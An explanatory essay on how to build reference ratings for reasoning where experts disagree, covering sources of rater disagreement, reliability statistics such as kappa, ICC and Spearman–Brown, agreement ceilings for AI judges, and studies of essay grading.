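# Building ground truth for domains where experts disagree about what good reasoning is

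## What could ground truth be where experts disagree about reasoning?

Ground truth is the set of answers or scores that researchers use to count a judgement right or wrong. For a theorem it comes from a proof checker, and for a weather forecast it comes from the next day's weather. Much reasoning is non-verifiable, meaning that in practice no proof, experiment or later event will show whether a philosophical argument works, how much merit a scientific paper has, or whether a plan for keeping advanced AI under control is sound. The usual substitute is a human score. Raters read the text and score it, usually with a rubric, which is a set of written criteria for what to score and how. One rater's score, or several raters' scores combined, then becomes the reference rating that stands in for ground truth. Developers now also train AI models, called judges, to do the scoring, and they use reference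 ratings both to train and to test them. But experts often give the same text very different scores.

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) contains texts arguing for various positions and critiques of those texts, each critique scored from 0 to 1. One position holds that the state should make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, first through housing quotas and then, if quotas fail, by relocating households with compensation, because where people live controls their access to schools, transport and credit. A four-sentence critique replies that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live, and that planners should not override it even to make people more equal. Four raters all gave this critique full marks for centrality, meaning that it attacks something essential to the position. They also all found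 it clear and rated its correctness at 0.75 or higher, but their overall scores were 0.13, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.70.

### Four sources of disagreement

The most mundane explanation for such a gap is that a rater made a mistake, such as skimming or misjudging a proportion. In this project, large gaps on correctness often came from raters eyeballing the share of true claims, and they were usually easy to settle. Raters tend to reject a mistaken score when they look at it again, and *VariErr NLI* (2024) uses this to detect errors. Four raters labelled 500 pairs of sentences according to whether one followed from the other, and wrote down their reasons. Later they judged the pooled labels and reasons, including their own. A label counted as an error if none of the raters who had chosen it still accepted their own reason for it. In one case, a label counted as an error even though another rater accepted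 the reason that its own author had rejected.

Raters can also interpret the text differently. Cooper and colleagues give the housing case as an example, in which raters disagreed about how far the position had already taken the objection into account. Anyone who proposes to relocate households presumably knows that people like to choose their neighbours. A rater who reads that concession into the position will find the critique weak, while a rater who considers only what is written will find that it exposes a serious omission. Differences of interpretation were perhaps the biggest source of hard-to-resolve disagreement in the dataset.

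Two raters may understand a text identically, agree on what makes reasoning good, and still rank two texts in opposite orders because they weigh the criteria differently. Kuhn, in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, listed five criteria that scientists share when they choose between theories: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Boyer Kassem (2026), in *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading*, explains that these criteria are imprecise and that scientists weigh them differently when they conflict. Suppose two raters both give critique A 0.9 for strength and 0.4 for clarity, and critique B 0.5 for strength and 0.9 for clarity. If the first rater gives strength 70% of the weight and clarity 30%, A scores 0.75 and B scores 0.62. If the second reverses those weights, A scores 0.55 and B scores 0.78, so the two raters prefer different critiques.

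Finally, raters may hold different standards of good reasoning. They may disagree about whether an appeal to intuition counts as evidence, or about how much detail a critique must supply before it refutes anything. Disagreement about detail was a common cause of large initial gaps among Cooper's raters. In a related case, they rated a critique of a position that likens selecting for a deaf child in IVF to deafening a newborn. The critique relies on the view that an act is wrong only if it makes some particular person worse off. That view appeals to many people at first sight but faces well-known objections. The raters did not always agree on how to weigh the critique's immediate force against objections that nobody in the exchange had raised.

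### Reliability, validity and noise

Inter-rater reliability is how far different raters give the same items the same scores, or put them in the same order. The idea comes from the theory of mental tests, which treats every observed score as a true score plus an error. Reliability is then the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from true scores:

reliability = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of errors)

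If real differences in quality contribute a variance of 0.03 and errors contribute 0.01, reliability is 0.75. Validity, which is separate from reliability, is how well the score measures the quality its users want to measure.

Raters can agree perfectly and still be wrong. Another position in the same dataset is an attempt to derive an "ought" from an "is". Its first premise is that "Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline" is one of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs, its second is that all her beliefs are true, and it concludes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". The objection is plausible but wrong, because the first premise only reports what somebody believes and could be true whatever Bertie's duties are. The "ought" comes in with the second premise. Three raters gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, while Claude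 Opus 4, an Anthropic model acting as judge, gave it 0.9. Suppose two hurried human raters made the same mistake as the model and both gave 0.9. Their scores would be perfectly reliable but have no validity, and no statistic computed from those scores alone would reveal the error. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) warns that two raters may agree consistently because they share a rule of thumb or learned from the same guidelines.

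*Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021), a book about why professionals judge identical cases differently, calls errors that people share "bias" and errors that they don't share "noise". In their summary of the book, Sibony and Sunstein illustrate bias with five shooters whose shots all land below and to the left of the bullseye, and noise with five whose shots scatter around it. Equal amounts of bias and noise add equally to the average squared error, which is the square of the bias plus the square of the noise. Their main example is criminal sentencing. In one study, the average sentence was seven years, and the difference between two judges picked at random was three and a half years.

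Noise comes in three kinds, which a few invented scores can illustrate. Ann scores three critiques 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Ben scores them 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. He ranks them as Ann does but is more generous. This difference is level noise, and subtracting 0.2 from each of his scores would remove it. Cara scores them 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2. Her average equals Ann's, but she prefers the second critique to the first. This difference in ranking is pattern noise, which adjusting for generosity can't remove. If Ann scores the critiques again on a bad day and gives them 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2, the change is occasion noise. According to Sibony and Sunstein, pattern noise is in many cases the largest of the three. The total can be very large. Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly that only about a quarter of a workplace performance rating relates to performance and that the rest is noise.

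Slips show up mostly as occasion noise. A demanding standard applied to everything looks like level noise, and differences of interpretation and weight look like pattern noise. But calling these differences "noise" assumes that they are unwanted. That is reasonable for court sentences, which should not depend on which judge hears the case, but it is less obvious for evaluations of arguments. The statistical model that Chew and colleagues propose has separate terms for a rater's general tendencies and for passing circumstances, much like level and occasion noise. It also has a term for a rater's stable understanding of a particular item. Kahneman and colleagues would call this variation pattern noise, whereas Chew and colleagues allow it to be part of that rater's own truth.

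### What the disagreement might mean

According to *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), people who build datasets have traditionally assumed that each item has one correct label and that averaging or voting will remove disagreement. This assumption is more defensible for arguments than it may sound. Many gaps close as soon as one rater points to something the other has missed. On one critique in Cooper's project, raters with opposite views about whether its conclusion was correct still largely agreed on its strength, which gives some support to the proposal to rate arguments rather than conclusions. The assumption also has philosophical backing in the Uniqueness Thesis, which Feldman (2005) defines in *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking* as the claim that a body of evidence allows only one reasonable response. If it is true, then 0.13 and 0.70 cannot both be reasonable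 scores from raters with the same text and background knowledge, even if nobody can tell which one is wrong. Character Lab's *Judgment Endnotes* state a milder version, in which people can reasonably expect that a matter of judgement, unlike a matter of opinion, has a correct answer and that qualified people will differ only within limits. A gap of 0.57 on a scale of 1 may be too wide to fit that description.

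The rival view is that two raters can differ without either being wrong. If good reasoning has several virtues and nothing fixes their relative weight, then a rater who prizes rigour and a rater who prizes insight are both applying the concept correctly. This relies on a contrast drawn in *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*: when two people disagree about a fact, at least one is mistaken, but they can legitimately agree to disagree about values. The paper also resists calling the criteria for choosing theories values, because the word suggests that scientists choose them freely. The best evidence for legitimate variation comes from Chew and colleagues, who reanalysed the sentence pairs from *VariErr NLI*. Compared with other items, ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of error when measured against the consensus label, but only 0.68 times the odds when measured against each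 rater's own verdict two months later. So raters who disagreed with the majority on an ambiguous item had mostly not been careless, and they still stood by their judgment.

That result should be discounted somewhat because the study had only four raters and the task was much simpler than judging an argument. Chew and colleagues also derived their measure of ambiguity from the labels themselves, so part of the ninefold figure follows from how they measured it. Raters can also stand by a wrong answer, and Chew and colleagues concede that a stable split may simply separate people who know the subject from people who do not.

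When raters hold different values, each still has a score that is correct by their own standards, but some items may have no correct score even for a single rater. When Cooper's raters discussed differences of less than 0.3 in the middle of the strength scale, they occasionally found no concrete reason for them, though a difference between scores of 0.01 and 0.1 usually had one. There may be no fact about whether a middling critique deserves 0.4 or 0.5.

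A more general argument comes from voting theory. *Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice* describes how the philosopher Samir Okasha applied Arrow's impossibility theorem to Kuhn's criteria. He concluded that no rule meeting certain desirable conditions can combine the rankings from several criteria into one overall ranking. Suppose insight ranks three critiques A, B, C; rigour ranks them B, C, A; and clarity ranks them C, A, B. Then A beats B on two of the three criteria, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. Raters can therefore agree on the criteria, and on how each critique does under each of them, without arriving at a best critique. The theorem applies most directly when the only inputs are rankings. Boyer Kassem avoids it by having scientists grade each theory on each criterion, which gives more information than a ranking, and finds that Kuhn's thesis that no unique algorithm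 settles the choice can still hold. Raters who score from 0 to 1 are in a similar position, because they can always compute a total, but the criteria do not settle whether 0.7 for clarity is worth as much as 0.7 for rigour.

### When the standards themselves are in dispute

Cases are hardest when raters don't share the standards that would let one correct another. Fogelin argued in *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (1985) that ordinary argument works only when people share a background of beliefs, preferences and procedures for settling disputes. Two people who disagree about how many triples a baseball player hit can look it up, because both accept the record book. A disagreement is deep when it comes from a clash between background commitments, which he calls framework propositions.

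Fogelin's main example is racial quotas in affirmative action. Opponents say that quotas are unfair because they help many people who never suffered from prejudice and burden many who never gained from it. Defenders answer that one group directed the prejudice at another, so the claim for redress belongs to the wronged group. The two sides may accept all the same history and statistics but still disagree about whether groups can have moral claims at all, and Fogelin admitted that he saw no way to settle that question. He concludes that such disputes lack the conditions for argument, so only persuasion remains.

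Two careful raters who disagree about the moral standing of groups may rate the strength of the opponents' argument against quotas very differently, one near 1 and the other near 0, without either misreading the text or the rubric. Fogelin grants that people can argue well or badly even in a deep disagreement, and that arguments on either side can be vague, slanted or question-begging. Raters could therefore still agree on whether an argument is clear, or whether it assumes what it sets out to prove, even when they can't agree on its strength.

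Feldman replies that deep disagreements do have rational resolutions, because suspending judgement is one. If two equally trustworthy encyclopedias name different winners of the 1955 World Series, both parties should stop believing either answer until they learn more. He sees no reason to treat "groups have moral standing" differently. The evidence supports the claim, counts against it, or is neutral, in which case both sides should suspend judgement. This seems right, but as Feldman himself says, it can resolve the disagreement without resolving the issue, and a dataset still needs a score. The rubric in Cooper's project lets raters express doubt by telling them to enter their degree of belief wherever they cannot tell whether a claim is correct. But a correctness score of 0.5 can then mean that half the claims are false or that the rater has no idea, and the score gives a judge trained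 on it no way to distinguish the two.

### Candidates for ground truth

Each way of choosing a ground truth relies on one of these views, usually implicitly. A later outcome is the most attractive choice where one is available. Using it assumes that the question will resolve in time to be useful, and that good reasoning and correct answers go together closely enough to judge the reasoning by the answer. An event that a forecaster rightly gives an 80% chance will still fail to happen one time in five, and a careless forecaster will sometimes be lucky, so outcomes are weak evidence about the quality of any single argument. They provide no evidence about whether groups have moral claims.

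A second candidate is the verdict of selected experts. In his 1757 essay "Of the Standard of Taste", Hume looked for a rule to reconcile people's conflicting sentiments about art. He found it in the joint verdict of critics with delicate taste, practice, wide comparison, freedom from prejudice and good sense. This assumes that someone can recognise these critics without already knowing the right verdicts. On the usual reading, it also assumes that the critics will converge. *The Chief Business of the True Judges in Hume's Standard of Taste* offers another interpretation, in which their joint verdict sets the standard because it includes blameless differences.

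Discussion can resolve some of experts' initial disagreements. Cooper and colleagues had raters spend seven to eight hours in meetings over 52 critiques, with instructions not to change their scores merely because others disagreed. Most of the large gaps shrank to 0.3 or less, but three stayed large, including the housing case. Treating the verdict after discussion as ground truth assumes that reasons moved the raters, rather than stamina or status, and that the group has no shared blind spot. Lugg (1986) gives some grounds for optimism about discussion in *Deep Disagreement and Informal Logic*, where he says that argument often produces common ground and doesn't have to start from it. A failure to agree this year therefore does not show that agreement is impossible, though it leaves this year's dataset without a score for those items.

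The remaining option is to keep the whole distribution of verdicts instead of choosing a single answer. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) recommends capturing disagreement where raters have to draw on their own beliefs and experience, and treating it as noise where it comes from inattention or unclear instructions. Keeping the distribution suits plural values and items with no settled score, although such items cause a separate problem when developers test a judge. But it assumes that someone has already removed the slips and that the right people are in the pool, since a panel that mostly believes in group rights will produce a different distribution from a panel of individualists. It also makes it harder to call a score mistaken, whether a minority or a majority gave it. If a third of a panel fell for the bad critique of Aunt Dahlia's argument and stood by it,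 the distribution would give their error a third of the weight.

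## How is agreement measured, and what ceiling does it set?

A project needs to know how far its raters agree, whether it keeps one score per text or a whole distribution, but there is no standard statistic for this. Winsteps' *Inter-rater and intra-rater Reliability*, a manual page for a program that analyses ratings, lists three things people may want to know: whether raters give the same score, whether they put the texts in the same order, and whether they give the correct score. Checking correctness requires an answer key, which non-verifiable reasoning lacks, so the usual statistics measure only whether raters agree on scores or order.

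### From percent agreement to the intraclass correlation

The simplest statistic is percent agreement. Suppose two raters read the same 80 critiques and each accepts 20. They both accept 10, both reject 50, and split on the other 20, so they agree 75% of the time, even though each rejected half of what the other accepted. Because both reject most critiques, they would often agree even if each picked 20 at random. On average, they would both accept 0.25 × 0.25 of the critiques and both reject 0.75 × 0.75, so their chance agreement is 62.5%.

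Cohen's kappa corrects for this by asking how much of the possible improvement over chance the raters achieved:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.75 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625), or 0.33. The result depends heavily on how many critiques the raters accept. If each had accepted half of them and they still agreed on 75%, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.50.

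Basic kappa ignores the size of a disagreement, so it penalises scores of 0.40 and 0.45 as much as scores of 0.1 and 0.9. Quadratic weighted kappa, long the standard in automated essay scoring, penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. But Albatarni and Elsayed (2026) show in *Quadratic Weighted Kappa Is Not Enough for Evaluating Automated Essay Scoring Models* that it can be unstable or misleading depending on the size of the dataset, the balance of the scores and the length of the scale.

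Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected from randomly shuffling all the scores among the items. It works with any number of raters, with missing scores, and with categories, ranks or quantities, which is why many dataset papers report it. But it gives one figure for the whole pool, so it can't show whether everyone differs a little or two camps differ a lot.

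Pearson's correlation measures how closely one rater's scores follow a straight line drawn through the other's. Spearman's rank correlation uses only the order of the scores. Neither is affected by differences in the raters' generosity. The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the items, so it estimates the reliability defined earlier. Some versions count generosity as error and others don't. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, use a version that counts it, because they want to know whether AI judges give the same scores as people, not just the same ranking.

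The choice of statistic matters a great deal. In the earlier example, Ann scored three critiques 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and Ben scored them 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The table gives each statistic for these scores.

| Statistic | Ann and Ben | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 0% | Chance, and the size of a disagreement |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.29 | The size of a disagreement |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.55 | Which raters disagree, and why |
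| ICC, counting generosity as error | 0.67 | Whether error comes from generosity or ranking |
| Pearson's correlation | 1.00 | Generosity and spread |

Larger datasets show the same pattern to a lesser degree. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for language models, used three AI judges to score 300 items. Alpha was 0.82 and the average correlation was 0.83, but the judges gave identical scores only 59% of the time.

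### One rater or the average of several

An ICC can describe a single rater or the average of a panel, and the two figures can differ widely. Suppose scores have a total variance of 1, with 0.33 from the quality all the raters are responding to and 0.67 from errors each makes independently. Two raters' scores share only the 0.33, so they correlate at 0.33. (The two raters with the 80 critiques also correlate at 0.33, since kappa equals the correlation when both accept the same share.) Averaging three raters leaves the shared variance unchanged and divides the error variance by three, to about 0.22. The reliability of the average is 0.33 / (0.33 + 0.22), or about 0.60.

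The Spearman–Brown formula does the same calculation for any number of raters. If r is the reliability of one rater and n is the number of raters, then

reliability of the average = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

When r is 0.33, ten raters give a reliability of about 0.83, and reaching 0.90 takes about 18 raters. *SCRIBE* (2026), a study that collected human ratings of meaning, used the same formula to estimate that a reliability of 0.90 takes about 14 raters per item when people rate items out of context, and 25 to 29 when they rate them in context.

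Real expert scores can look much like this invented example. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, analysed reviewers' scores for 2,076 grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 72 handled by the American Institute of Biological Sciences. A single reviewer's score had a reliability of 0.34 at the NIH and 0.37 at the institute, while the average of three reviewers' scores had 0.61 and 0.64. A common rule of thumb calls anything below 0.4 "poor" and anything from 0.6 to 0.74 "good", so the same reviewers' scores rate as poor individually and good when three are averaged.

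The gap between the reliability of a panel's average and that of a single rater is wider for large panels. Li and colleagues report a reliability of 0.957 for the average of twelve graduate students, which by Spearman–Brown implies about 0.65 for one student. A reported reliability of 0.95 therefore means little unless the reader knows how many raters were averaged.

### Why a perfect judge can't score 1

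In 1904, as Traub, in *Classical Test Theory in historical Perspective*, recounts, Charles Spearman showed how to correct a correlation for errors of measurement. Noise in either set of scores pulls their correlation towards zero, an effect known as attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one score × reliability of the other)

Suppose one score comes from an AI judge and the other is the reference rating. If the judge is perfect and has no noise, the true correlation and the judge's reliability are both 1. The observed correlation then equals the square root of the reference rating's reliability, which is the agreement ceiling.

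Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, derives the ceiling on a judge's correlation with the reference rating. The reference rating is the true score plus an error. A perfect judge returns the true score, and since the error is uncorrelated with it, the covariance between judge and reference equals the variance of the true scores. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives the correlation, which is the square root of the true-score variance over the total variance of the reference ratings. If raters correlate with each other at 0.33, a perfect judge would correlate at about 0.57 with one rater, 0.77 with the average of three and 0.91 with the average of ten.

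"Perfect" here is relative to the true score, which this theory defines as the average that an unlimited number of similar raters would give. That average may not be the score the argument deserves.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to estimate how well a judge would correlate with noiseless ratings. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) tested a model that predicts how safe people think a street looks. A single rating had a reliability of only 0.138 and the averaged ratings had 0.525, which put the ceiling at 0.737. Correcting for this noise raises the model's correlation from 0.262 to 0.355. Noisy ratings therefore explain part of the low correlation, but most of the shortfall comes from the model.

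### Agreement between two raters is not the ceiling

A machine judge can agree with raters more than they agree with one another, though people often assume it can't. When two raters correlate at 0.33, noise in both sets of ratings lowers the correlation. When a rater is compared with a noiseless judge, only the rater's scores contain noise, so the correlation can reach 0.57.

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, used simulations to test whether agreement between raters limits how well a model can perform. Two artificial raters each gave noisy yes-or-no labels to half of 1,000 items, and a simple model learned from all the labels. On 100 new items, the raters agreed with each other at an average kappa of 0.16, while the model agreed with them at about 0.35. The model kept its advantage when one rater was systematically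 more inclined to say yes, because it learned a compromise closer to each rater than they were to each other. It could lose the advantage when the raters used information the model didn't have.

Real scoring models have also exceeded the agreement between human raters while staying below the estimated ceiling. In Uto's analysis of a public set of student essays, pairs of human raters reached an average weighted kappa of 0.75, a strong published model had reached 0.82, and the estimated ceiling was 0.93. For essays by English learners, the corresponding figures were 0.50, 0.69 and 0.82. The comparison with the published models is rough because their test conditions differed somewhat from Uto's. A more basic model that Uto ran on the same data matched the human raters on the first set, at 0.75, and slightly exceeded them on the English learners' essays, at 0.54.

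Beating human–human agreement is therefore a weak achievement, especially when the test compares the judge with an average. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) found that an AI judge correlated with the mean score of 16 experts better than pairs of experts correlated with each other. But averaging removes most of the noise in individual scores, so the judge was compared with a less noisy target than the experts were. If experts correlate at 0.33, a judge exactly as noisy as one of them would correlate at about 0.54 with the average of 16, and would beat the human benchmark without being any better than a single expert.

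A fairer test compares the judge with a single rater on the same target. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) does this by correlating each rater with the average of the others. Uto gives a formula for the score expected of a judge with human-level noise: the square root of the product of one rater's reliability and the reference rating's reliability. Uehara (2026) tested it in *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* with unusually good data, in which about 80 trained raters had scored the same 140 recordings of spoken English. Pairs of raters correlated at 0.39 on average. The formula predicted that one rater would correlate with the consensus at 0.60, and the measured figure was 0.62. Uehara's automated scorer reached 0.82, ahead of 81% of the raters, against a ceiling of 0.99.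 This is good evidence that a machine can match a consensus better than a typical trained rater can, at least for fluency, where pauses and speed carry much of the information, whereas the strength of an argument has no comparable physical measure.

When a panel of AI judges is compared with a panel of humans, the right benchmark is how well a second human panel would agree with the first. In M-GATE, the average of three AI judges correlated at 0.78 with the average of three humans. The paper calls this at least as high as human agreement, because individual humans correlated with each other at about 0.71. But by the Spearman–Brown formula, that figure implies that two separate panels of three humans would correlate at about 0.88. The AI panel falls short of that, so it is probably measuring something a little different from what the humans measure.

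### Shared bias

All of these ceilings assume that raters make independent errors. Uto warns that if raters share a bias, averaging won't remove it and the real ceiling will be lower than the formula gives.

Suppose all the raters like confident prose, which is unrelated to quality. Of the 0.33 of variance they share, 0.22 comes from quality and 0.11 from confident prose. The raters still correlate at 0.33, and the formula still gives a ceiling of 0.91 for the average of ten. But a judge that tracked quality alone would correlate with that average at only 0.74, and even an unlimited number of raters would raise that only to 0.82. A judge that also rewarded confident prose could reach the full 0.91, so a developer who selected judges by agreement would pick the biased one.

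Conferring can also create shared errors. If raters see one another's scores or feel pressure to conform, their agreement rises even if nobody has read the texts more carefully. The Winsteps page treats agreement far above what its model predicts as a sign that raters are not working independently. It suggests that raters who give identical scores more than 90% of the time are behaving like "rating machines", and that analysts should consider not modelling them as independent experts.

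### Several schools of raters

The formula also assumes that all raters are trying to measure the same quality. If a large pool is split evenly between two schools, and raters correlate at 0.66 within a school and 0 across schools, the average correlation is again about 0.33, and the formula gives a ceiling of 0.57 against one rater. A judge that follows the first school perfectly would correlate at 0.81 with that school's members, well above this ceiling, and at 0 with everyone else. A judge that averages the two schools' views would correlate at 0.57 with every rater, even though no rater holds that averaged view.

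An overall statistic can easily hide such a split. In an example dataset on the Winsteps page, three senior scientists each give 35 ratings to their junior colleagues. Overall, their ratings match exactly 31% of the time, slightly more than the 25% expected of independent raters. But when the analyst removes one scientist, Brahe, the other two agree 51% of the time, about twice the expected rate. A table of correlations between each pair of raters would reveal this kind of pattern, if the pairs share enough items to estimate it.

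### Restricted range

Reliability is the share of variance in scores that comes from true differences between items, so it falls when the items are more alike. If raters see only good critiques, the variance of true scores might fall from 0.33 to 0.10. Even if the raters are as careful as before, with an error variance of 0.67, one rater's reliability would then drop from 0.33 to 0.13, and a perfect judge's correlation with that rater would drop from 0.57 to 0.36.

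Pier and colleagues had reviewers score 25 grant proposals that the NIH had already funded and found a reliability of zero, which other authors then cited as evidence that peer review is completely arbitrary. Erosheva and colleagues showed that this result implies little about the full range of proposals. In their NIH data, the estimated reliability among the best-scoring applications was exactly zero until they included at least 69% of all applications. It was also zero or close to it among the worst-scoring 45%. With only two or three reviewers per proposal, the usual estimation method can return zero when the true value is above zero.

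Their demonstration probably exaggerates the effect somewhat. They chose the "best" applications using the same scores whose reliability they then measured, which narrows the differences between average scores more than an independent selection would. The main point still holds. Low agreement on proposals that have all passed a demanding filter shows that reviewers struggle to rank good work, but it doesn't show how well they separate good work from bad.

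Sample selection can also inflate agreement. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) warns that its agreement figures benefit from a sample chosen to cover a wide range of scores. Pooling different tasks has a similar effect. Li and colleagues found an ICC of 0.853 between the average human and the average AI judge when they pooled six benchmarks, but on three of the six it was below 0.6. A dataset padded with obviously terrible arguments would likewise produce high agreement, but that figure would be a poor guide to agreement on the hard cases. Gwet's *Handbook of Inter-Rater Reliability* (2021) covers Finn's coefficient, an alternative for populations whose members are too alike for an ICC.

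Small samples make the estimated ceiling less certain. For the 72 applications in Erosheva's smaller dataset, the 95% confidence interval for one reviewer's reliability is 0.22 to 0.52, so the ceiling against one reviewer could be anywhere from 0.47 to 0.72. A judge that appears to beat its ceiling may have done so by chance.

### When the same rater scores twice

A correlation of 0.33 between two raters can mean that they hold different opinions or that they hold similar opinions but score them inconsistently. Researchers can tell which by having each rater score some items again without seeing the earlier scores. If each rater's two sets of scores correlate at 0.90, the attenuation formula divides 0.33 by 0.90 to give a correlation of 0.37 between the raters' stable opinions, so they really do disagree. If each rater's two sets correlate at only 0.40, the same formula gives 0.83, so their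 opinions are similar and the low agreement comes mostly from inconsistent scoring.

Having each rater score everything several times would help a lot when raters are unsteady but hardly at all when they are steady. The ceiling also changes, because a judge that learned one steady rater's personal standards could correlate with that rater at up to 0.95 (the square root of 0.90), while a judge that tracked only what raters have in common could reach only 0.57. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) builds on the same distinction by estimating each rater's consistency and using it to separate stable opinions from noise before scoring a model.

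Raters who remember their first scores will look more self-consistent than they are. A rater's self-agreement is also not an upper limit for a machine. In the basic simulation by Richie and colleagues, the model beat two raters who followed identical rules. Those raters could equally have been one person who labelled the training items once and the test items twice. AI judges are inconsistent too, which lowers their observed correlations in the same way. An otherwise perfect judge with a reliability of 0.80 would correlate with the average of three raters at 0.69 instead of 0.77.

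### The scale changes the figures

Li and colleagues asked their twelve students and six AI models to score 150 items three times, on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, with fractions allowed. A change of units alone would not affect agreement, but the ICC between the human and AI averages was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100. Li and colleagues recommend 0–5, though not as a universal rule, because agreement on open-ended questions from MT-Bench, a test of chatbots, was highest on 0–10. With only 25 items per benchmark, such reversals may be due to chance. In Erosheva's two datasets, grant reviewers used different scales, one from 1 to 5 in steps of 0.1 and the other from 1 to 9 in whole numbers, but reliability was nearly the same.

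Turning scores into yes-or-no verdicts lowers measured agreement much more. If two raters' scores follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.50, and each rater accepts the better half of the critiques, they will agree on about 67% of the verdicts. Chance agreement is 50%, so kappa will be 0.33. Their opinions haven't changed, but a critique just above one rater's threshold and just below the other's now counts as a complete disagreement. A perfect judge's scores would correlate at 0.71 with either rater's scores, but if the judge also has to answer yes or no, its verdicts would correlate at only 0.50 with either rater's verdicts.

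## How far do graders agree on philosophical and argumentative writing?

The best-known early study of disagreement among essay raters is *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (Diederich, French and Carlton, 1961). Its 53 raters used nine grades to mark 300 papers by first-year college students of widely varying ability. The raters were college English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers, and business executives. Diederich and colleagues did not tell them what to reward, because they wanted to find out why educated people disagree about writing when they use their own standards.

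No paper received fewer than five different grades, and 94% received seven, eight or all nine. These figures overstate the disagreement, because adding raters can only widen the range. If raters' grades had a standard deviation of two grades and correlated at 0.7, which would be good agreement for essays, 53 raters would still spread a typical paper over about six grades. The median correlation between two raters, 0.31, is more informative. At that level of agreement, a perfect judge would correlate at about 0.56 with one rater, while the average of all 53 would have a reliability of about 0.96.

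### Five schools of raters

Diederich and colleagues grouped raters using factor analysis, which is normally used to group test questions that the same people tend to get right. They correlated the grades of all 1,378 pairs of raters and looked for a few shared preferences that could explain the pattern. More than half of the variability in grades was random error or the taste of a single rater. The rest included substantial agreement about general merit and five "schools of thought", which later writers usually describe by what their members rewarded: ideas, organisation, correct mechanics, wording, and personal style or "flavour".

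Raters in each field agreed slightly better with the English teachers than with one another, so the schools did not simply divide by profession.

Researchers had suspected that such schools existed for at least a decade. In *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers*, Torgerson and Green (1950) found a large general factor and three weak groups among 20 raters of 38 essays, but warned that the groups might be due to chance. A correlation of 0.31 has a standard error of about 0.15 with 38 essays and about 0.05 with 300, so the data behind the 1961 schools are much firmer. Deciding how many schools there are and how to interpret them still takes judgement. Haswell argues in *Paul B. Diederich?* that Diederich's unpublished papers call for a new interpretation of the 1961 analysis.

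If the schools are real, the reliability of 0.96 applies only to this mixture of raters. A panel with twice as many members from the school that rewards ideas would produce somewhat different averages that could be just as reliable.

### How rubrics and training raise agreement

Diederich and colleagues meant their study as a step towards closer agreement, which testing organisations have since pursued with rubrics, training and monitoring. Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, in *Marking consistency metrics*, describe how monitoring works in the school exams overseen by Ofqual, England's exams regulator. Senior examiners choose some real answers and give each a "definitive" mark, which serves as the reference rating. Exam boards then mix these answers into each rater's workload, typically at about 5% of the total, and the rater can't tell which ones they are. A rater whose marks fall too far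 from the definitive ones may receive guidance or retraining, or have to stop marking.

Agreement under such systems is much higher than in Diederich's study. Rhead and colleagues cite Supovitz, MacGowan and Slattery (1997), whose raters gave identical scores to 55–72% of reading and writing tasks on a nine-point scale. By comparison, if grades have a standard deviation of two points and correlate at 0.31, raters will match exactly only about 17% of the time. Some of the difference may arise because raters match more often when the work is more uniform or when they use fewer of the available points.

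Some agreement also comes from removing raters. In *Marking consistency studies*, Holmes, Morin and colleagues had teams of up to eight raters mark the same 100 exam scripts for each of 23 exam papers. The raters first marked practice material and, where necessary, discussed their marks with the principal examiner, the person in charge of marking that paper. Afterwards, the principal examiners reviewed a sample of everyone's marking, and the researchers excluded any rater the examiners called "problematic". By the report's counts, that removed 24 of 173 raters. Of the 24 removed, 21 marked English language or literature, although only 91 of all the raters did. None of the 24 mathematics raters were excluded. An excluded English rater may have been careless or may have had different standards for good work from the principal examiner, and we can't tell which from the agreement among the remaining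 raters.

### Does the agreement come from grading less?

Critics have long suspected that rater training produces agreement by getting readers to disregard what they would otherwise value. Charney made a similar argument in *The Validity of Using Holistic Scoring to Evaluate Writing* (1984) and also warned that quick overall scores may depend on superficial features such as handwriting and length. Broad objected in *What We Really Value* (2003) that a short rubric conceals much of what writing teachers care about when they discuss real texts.

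Philosophy has a similar dispute about grading originality. The International Philosophy Olympiad, an essay competition for school students, lists relevance, coherence, philosophical understanding, persuasive power and originality in its rubric. Pfister, in *Evaluation and Grading of Philosophy Essays at the International Philosophy Olympiad*, argues that originality is too subjective to grade. A student who raises sceptical doubts about knowledge may have thought of them independently or studied them in class, and the raters usually don't know which. But many philosophers would hesitate to call a competent, wholly derivative essay as good as one with a new idea in it.

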